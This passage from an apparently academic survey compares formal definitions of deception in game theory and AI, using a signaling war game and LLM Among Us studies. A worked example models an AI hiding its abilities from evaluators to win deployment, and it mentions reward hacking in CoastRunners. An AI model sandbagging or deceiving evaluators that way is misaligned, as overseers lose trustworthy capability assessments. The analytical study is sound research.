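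The third condition is also hard to apply, because researchers would have to find out what a model believes, which is about as hard as finding out what it intends. The condition allows deception even when the receiver's belief is true, if the sender is mistaken. The definition of sustained deception compares the receiver's beliefs with the truth instead, so it is not quite consistent with the third condition.

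The survey applies the definition to other people's results and runs no experiments of its own. The definition fits some of these results well, such as programs that bluff at poker, but fits others less well. In the boat-racing game CoastRunners, for example, an AI learned to collect points by going in circles instead of finishing the race. The survey treats the circling as a signal to the reward function, which responds with a high score. But a reward function has no beliefs, so the second and third conditions cannot apply. The AI exploited a badly designed score without deceiving anyone, unless its designers took the score as evidence that it could race.

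### Players with different games in mind

All these definitions concern what a receiver believes about the world. Foxabbott and colleagues model players who are also wrong about the game and about one another. They do not offer a new definition of deception, but their model can describe cases that are hard to capture with the existing definitions.

The basic unit is a subjective game, which consists of a graph with probabilities and payoffs, and each player's beliefs about which subjective game is the real one. The theorist lists all the subjective games and marks one as correct. Because the games refer to one another, even two can represent endless layers of beliefs about beliefs. The only restriction is that players know their own beliefs.

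Take the AI described earlier, which mistakes a test of its honesty for a test of dangerous abilities. It has high abilities with a probability of 0.1, and it gets 1 if the human deploys it and −1 otherwise. Not deploying it is worth 0 to the human. The two versions of the game differ in what deployment is worth:

| | The human sees the AI's abilities | Deploying is worth 1 to the human if | Deploying is worth −5 to the human if |
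|---|---|---|---|
| the real game | yes | the AI reported honestly | the AI reported dishonestly |
| the game the AI has in mind | no | its abilities are low | its abilities are high |

In the AI's version, always appearing weak is a sound plan, because the human would expect 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 5 = 0.4 from deploying an AI that appears weak, which is more than zero.

In reality the human rejects a capable AI that does this. That outcome is not an equilibrium of either game, because the AI would gain by being honest in the real game and the human would gain by deploying the AI in the imagined one. A definition that applies only at an equilibrium, such as the 2022 incentive to deceive, therefore does not cover the AI's attempt to deceive.

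Foxabbott and colleagues prove that their games always have equilibria of the usual kind, but they consider these unrealistic when players disagree about the game. They suggest cutting off the layers of belief at some depth, working out the best response at the deepest layer, then moving up one layer at a time. In this case, the method gives the intuitive prediction that the AI hides its abilities and the human rejects it.

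The evidence consists of proofs, including one that these graphs are equivalent to game trees in which players hold inconsistent beliefs. Nobody has yet recovered such layers of belief from a trained model, so the theorist must specify them. Like hypergames, the graphs also omit the source of a mistaken belief, so they would not show whether the evaluators had deceived the AI first by leading it to think that they could not see its abilities.

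It also doesn't explain why experience fails to correct such a mistake. *Epistemic Traps* (2026) gives one answer, for an agent that is wrong about its chance of getting caught. Suppose that, compared with being honest, the agent gains 1 from an undetected deception and loses 4 from a detected one. Deception is then better than honesty on average only if the chance of detection is below 20%. If the real chance is 30%, but the agent can't represent any chance above 10%, it will keep deceiving however often it gets caught. An agent that can only represent chances above 20% will always be honest. The first agent loses on average by deceiving, so a definition that requires the sender to benefit on average would not count it as a deceiver.

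### What experimenters count

Many experimenters use none of these definitions. In *Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI*, Starace, Baumgaertner and Soule (2026) describe their review of 18 papers on deceptive algorithms in games. They found that 39% of the papers gave no formal definition of deception. The papers came from research on tabletop games, cybersecurity and AI-driven game environments, three fields that had no common vocabulary or way of measuring deception.

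*Deception and Communication in Autonomous Multi-Agent Systems* uses categories from a psychological theory called interpersonal deception theory, which distinguishes saying something false, concealing information, and equivocating (being vague enough to deny it later). The researchers used these categories to code what players said in 1,100 text-only games of Among Us, played by copies of the 2024 language model Llama 3.2 in groups of four to eight. In this party game, crewmates try to finish tasks while hidden impostors kill them off, and the survivors meet to discuss whom to eject.

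Most of the deceptive remarks were equivocation, and outright falsehoods were rare. Players deceived more under social pressure, but deception was not reliably linked to winning. Impostors still won more often than crewmates, largely because the crewmates had trouble coordinating. The researchers suggest that the models were vague because their training for accuracy conflicted with the demands of the game.

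That is plausible, but a vague remark could equally come from a weak player with nothing useful to say. The result also doesn't fit well with the paper's own idea of deception as an action that shifts other players' beliefs and votes. If the remarks seldom helped impostors win, some may not have changed any beliefs or votes.

The choice of working definition can determine whether a study finds deception. Suppose an impostor in the game Among Us kills someone in a room called Electrical, then truthfully tells the meeting that it has been all over the ship and that many players pass through Electrical.

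| What the experimenter counts | Is the remark deceptive? |
|---|---|
| false statements | no |
| statements that contradict the speaker's own belief, as in MASK | no |
| vague or evasive remarks | yes |
| remarks that make listeners' beliefs less accurate | only if the crew suspects the impostor less afterwards |
| misleading remarks that benefit the speaker | only if the crew's mistake also helps the impostor |

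An experimenter can apply the first three standards by studying only the speaker. The last two also depend on the crewmates, so the same impostor could seem more deceptive just because its crewmates were more trusting.

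## Do the definitions agree about the same player?

In the war game, 90% of senders are strong, every sender defends, and the receiver attacks only those who retreat. We apply each definition to the same case, a weak sender who defends and escapes attack. Sahbane and colleagues applied only the causal definition to this case, so we made the other calculations from their game's payoffs and probabilities.

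### A weak sender that always defends

Since all senders defend, seeing a defence leaves the receiver's belief at 0.9 for "strong" and 0.1 for "weak". Sobel compares this with what the receiver would have believed after a retreat. Let r be the probability that it would then have given to weakness. Sobel's formula requires a number p below 1 such that

0.1 = p × r,

so the weak sender deceives if r is above 0.1, and otherwise does not. Nobody ever retreats, so Bayes' rule cannot supply r.

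The payoffs narrow it down, however. Weak senders keep defending only if the receiver attacks at least half of those who retreat, and it has reason to do so only if r is at least 0.5. That leaves three cases:

| Belief in weakness after a retreat (r) | Receiver's best response to a retreat | Weak sender's defence, by Sobel's definitions | Can always defending be an equilibrium? |
|---|---|---|---|
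| 0.1 or less | hold back | not deceptive | no |
| between 0.1 and 0.5 | hold back | deceptive but not damaging | no |
| 0.5 or more | attack (or either, at exactly 0.5) | deceptive and damaging | yes |

In equilibrium, we don't need to know r exactly, because the defence is deceptive at every value of r for which weak senders defend. The defence is also a bluff, because if the receiver knew the sender was weak, the sender would retreat and get 1 instead of defending and getting 0.

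A trained receiver may have learned to attack retreating senders without having anything we could call a belief about them. The defence is still damaging, because damage depends only on how the receiver responds to each move. But without r, we can't say whether the defence is deceptive.

By Skyrms's definition, the weak sender deceives nobody, because defending does not change the probability of any state. His other conditions hold, though. The sender gets 2, when it could have got at most 1 from a receiver that knew its strength, and the receiver gets 0 instead of 1. Fallis and Lewis reject much of Skyrms's analysis but would agree with him here, since they call a signal that senders use in every state "simply uninformative".

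The forum post *Maybe Lying Can't Exist?!* is less ready to conclude that a mimic isn't deceptive just because receivers have "priced in" the mimicry. It points to an asymmetry between the real mates, who use the flash to inform, and the predators, who exploit it. The war game has a similar asymmetry. A strong sender would defend even if nobody were watching, while a weak one defends only because of how the receiver would respond to a retreat.

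For Artiga and Paternotte, the verdict depends on what the receiver represents. Maintaining a false representation is enough for deception, but hiding the truth is not. In their example, an animal that blends into its background may deceive a predator that already represents the place as empty of prey, but not one that has no representation of prey. Similarly, the weak sender deceives a receiver that starts out representing it as strong. If the receiver represents only the odds, the sender is only hiding its weakness.

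Ettinger and Jehiel require an erroneous inference, and a receiver that stays at 0.9 has not made one. To introduce an error, suppose that the receiver is able to attack in only 20% of its encounters with senders. In the other 80%, weak senders have nothing to fear and retreat, as they prefer. If the receiver keeps one record for all encounters, its belief in strength after a defence is

0.9 / (0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1) = 0.9 / 0.92 ≈ 0.98.

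The correct figure when it is able to attack is 0.9. But Ettinger and Jehiel also require the sender to exploit the error, and it is doubtful that this sender does, because the receiver would hold back at 0.9 anyway. The pooled record has more effect on how the receiver treats retreats. Only weak senders retreat in that record, so the receiver attacks any sender that retreats, which is why weak senders defend.

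The error matters more if 60% of senders are weak. The receiver's belief after a defence is then 0.4 / (0.4 + 0.2 × 0.6), or about 0.77, when it should be 0.4. The receiver holds back and earns 0.4 on average, although attacking would earn it 0.6. This is deception by Ettinger and Jehiel's definition.

Under Sobel's definition, the weak sender in both versions deceives a receiver with a pooled record, because retreating would have revealed its weakness. Sobel reached a similar conclusion about Ettinger and Jehiel's own two-round game, in which a player's first move leads the opponent to a belief of 2/3 when the correct figure is 1/2. He calls the move strongly deceptive, damaging and a bluff. For his purposes, where the belief comes from matters less than whether the deceiver understands it.

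A hypergame analyst would find that neither player misperceives the game, because both know the moves, the payoffs and the odds. Even the receiver with the pooled record understands the game correctly and is wrong only about how weak senders behave in it.

In the possible-worlds logics, the receiver considers it possible that the sender is strong or weak, both before and after the defence, so it believes neither. The sender has not lied, because defending states nothing. If we assume the sender intends to hide its weakness, it is withholding information in Sakama and colleagues' sense. But this would be deception only if the receiver came to believe that the sender was strong, and a probability of 0.9 is not full belief.

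Under the causal definition, the weak sender does deceive. The receiver counts as believing that the sender is strong because it holds back, and the sender would be honest if it were sure of being spared.

### Defending half the time

Now suppose that weak senders defend in only half of their rounds and retreat in the rest. In 1,000 rounds, 900 strong senders and 50 weak ones defend. A defence therefore raises the probability that the sender is strong from 0.9 to about 0.95 (900/950) and lowers the probability that it is weak from 0.1 to about 0.05. When the sender is weak, both changes make the receiver's beliefs less accurate, and the sender still gains at the receiver's expense. Under Skyrms's definition, the weak sender's defence is now deceptive, although weak senders defend half as often as before and the receiver earns more on average.

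| Share of weak senders that defend | Defences by weak senders in 1,000 rounds | Probability of weakness after a defence | Information about weakness | Receiver's average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10 | 0.011 | −3.2 bits | 0.99 |
| 50% | 50 | 0.053 | −0.9 bits | 0.95 |
| 90% | 90 | 0.091 | −0.1 bits | 0.91 |
| 100% | 100 | 0.100 | 0 bits | 0.90 |

The change is more gradual than the verdicts suggest. Each defence by a weak sender misleads less as such defences become more common, and stops misleading only when weak senders always defend.

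Skyrms's exact wording does not avoid this result. In the passage that Fallis and Lewis quote, a signal can mislead by "diminishing the probability of the state in which it is sent" or by raising the probability of another state, and the defence does both. Deception also requires senders to send the signal "systematically". The defence can meet this requirement even if a sender who tosses a coin is not systematic, because, as Fallis and Lewis note, a mixed policy can also describe a population in which different senders follow different fixed rules. If half of all weak senders defended every time, the probabilities would be the same, and those senders would be systematic.

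Fallis and Lewis's corrections to Skyrms do not change the verdict either. Their objection about the ball and the cups applies only when there are at least three states. With two, they say, lowering the probability of the true state clearly makes the receiver's beliefs less accurate. They also want evidence that the sender's gain explains why it uses the signal. Here a weak sender earns 2 by defending and 1 by retreating, for an average of 1.5. Defending earns more than that average, so learning will make defending more common, as with the amphibious females who pass as terrestrial.

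By this standard, a sender that learns the war game by trial and error deceives during training and stops deceiving once it has learned to defend every time. If its learning rule only brings its rate of defending close to 100%, it never quite stops deceiving. This is hard to accept, because the receiver does worst when the sender always defends.

Martínez thinks Skyrms focuses too much on individual signals and too little on the channel that sender and receiver create together. A channel can be measured by its mutual information, which here is how much the receiver's actions reveal, on average, about the sender's strength. The channel carries 0.47 bits a round with an honest sender, 0.19 with the half-time sender and none with a sender who always defends. This ranking puts always defending last, which seems right, but mutual information can't define deception because babbling also carries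 no information.

The results under the other definitions are much the same as before. Under Sobel's definition, r is now 1 because weak senders sometimes retreat and strong ones never do. The defence is therefore deceptive, and we no longer have to guess what a retreat would mean. Under Ettinger and Jehiel's definition, a receiver that correctly arrives at 0.95 has made no error. In the causal game, the half-time policy earns 2.85 on average and honesty earns 2.80. If the receiver were sure to hold back, honesty would earn more (3.0 against 2.95), so the sender still intends to avoid attack and therefore deceives.

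### A receiver that never attacks

Suppose engineers train a sender against the usual receiver, freeze the sender's policy, and then pair it with a receiver that never attacks. The sender still defends when it is weak and gets 2, although it could now get 3 by retreating.

This is not deception under the causal definition. The sender's move does not affect what the receiver does, and honesty earns more than always defending, so avoiding attack cannot be the sender's reason for its policy in this game. The condition on belief also fails if the receiver would hold back even after seeing that the sender was weak, because such a receiver has no belief about the sender's strength by the behavioural definition.

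There is also no deception under Sobel's definition if the receiver ignores the sender and keeps its belief at 0.9 after both moves, as in babbling. But a receiver that never attacks could still learn from what it sees. Sobel remarks that there is no deception in a pooling equilibrium if the receiver would respond to unsent signals with the same action. However, his formal result requires the same *belief*, and he later gives an example in which different beliefs lead to the same action.

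Because of this difference, Sobel's definition and the causal one can disagree. Suppose the receiver would put the probability of weakness at 0.4 after a retreat, but a weak sender keeps it at 0.1 by defending. The receiver would hold back in either case, since strength is still more likely. Under Sobel's definition, defending is deceptive here, although it damages nobody. Under the causal definition it is not, because it does not change what the receiver does.

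Under Skyrms's definition, a sender can deceive a receiver that ignores it. Skyrms calculates the probability of weakness after a defence from what senders do, so if a weak sender defends half the time, that probability is 0.05 whether or not the receiver pays attention. The weak sender also meets his condition that the sender benefits, if we compare its payoff with what it would get from a receiver that knew its strength and responded optimally. Fallis and Lewis have grounds for denying that this is deception, because the sender would do better to retreat and learning would make its defences rarer.

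### Baseline, belief and intention

Skyrms and Sobel disagree about the sender that always defends because they compare the receiver's belief with different baselines. We can see this by changing only the baseline in each definition. If Sobel compared the receiver's belief after a defense with the prior, he would find that defending changes nothing. If Skyrms compared it with the belief after a retreat that revealed weakness, he would find that defending lowers the probability of the true state from 1 to 0.1. Abdulhai and colleagues' regret about beliefs uses the prior as its baseline, as Skyrms does, so it is zero for the sender that always defends and positive when a weak sender defends half the time.

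Ettinger and Jehiel compare the receiver's belief with the one it would hold if it fully understood the sender's policy. This makes sense if we want to know whether the receiver has made a mistake. Sobel's baseline works better in this game for judging what the sender did to the receiver, because the sender does not stop counting as deceptive just because the receiver learns to defend more often. But to use it, we have to know what the receiver would think after a move it may never see.

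The logicians' verdict depends on how high a probability belief requires. If 0.9 were enough, the receiver would believe that the weak sender was strong, and withholding would become deception. If belief required 0.92, the receiver would believe this only when weak senders defended half the time, so the logicians would agree with Skyrms. The causal definition needs no such threshold. The receiver holds back whether its confidence is 0.51 or 0.95, and the definition treats both as the same belief.

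To isolate intention, suppose that weak senders also preferred to defend, and that the receiver still treated a retreat as a sign of weakness. Both players would act as before and the receiver would hold the same beliefs, so the defence would still be deceptive under Sobel's definition. It would not be deceptive under the causal definition, because a weak sender that was sure of being spared would get 3 by defending and only 2 by retreating. Sobel's term "bluff" distinguishes this case from the original, because the defence would no longer be a bluff if the sender would defend even against a receiver that knew it was weak.

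The table shows whether a weak sender deceives the receiver by defending. In the "ignores the sender" column, the sender always defends, and the receiver never attacks and keeps its belief at 0.9.

| Definition | Always defends | Defends half the time | Receiver ignores the sender | What the verdict depends on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sobel | yes, if a retreat would have made weakness seem more likely | yes | no | the belief after another available signal |
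| Skyrms | no | yes | no | the change from the prior |
| Fallis and Lewis | no | yes | no | accuracy compared with the prior, and whether the sender's gain explains the signal |
| Artiga and Paternotte | only if the receiver represents the sender as strong | only if the receiver represents the sender as strong | no, since defending has no effect | the content of the receiver's representation |
| Ettinger and Jehiel, correct inference | no | no | no | whether the inference is wrong |
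| Ettinger and Jehiel, pooled record | doubtful, since the error changes no action | doubtful, for the same reason | no | whether the sender exploits the error |
| hypergames | no misperceived game | no misperceived game | no misperceived game | whether a player has the wrong game in mind |
| possible-worlds logic | no, only withholding | no, only withholding | no | full belief |
| causal games | yes | yes | no | what the receiver does, and the honest policy as reference |
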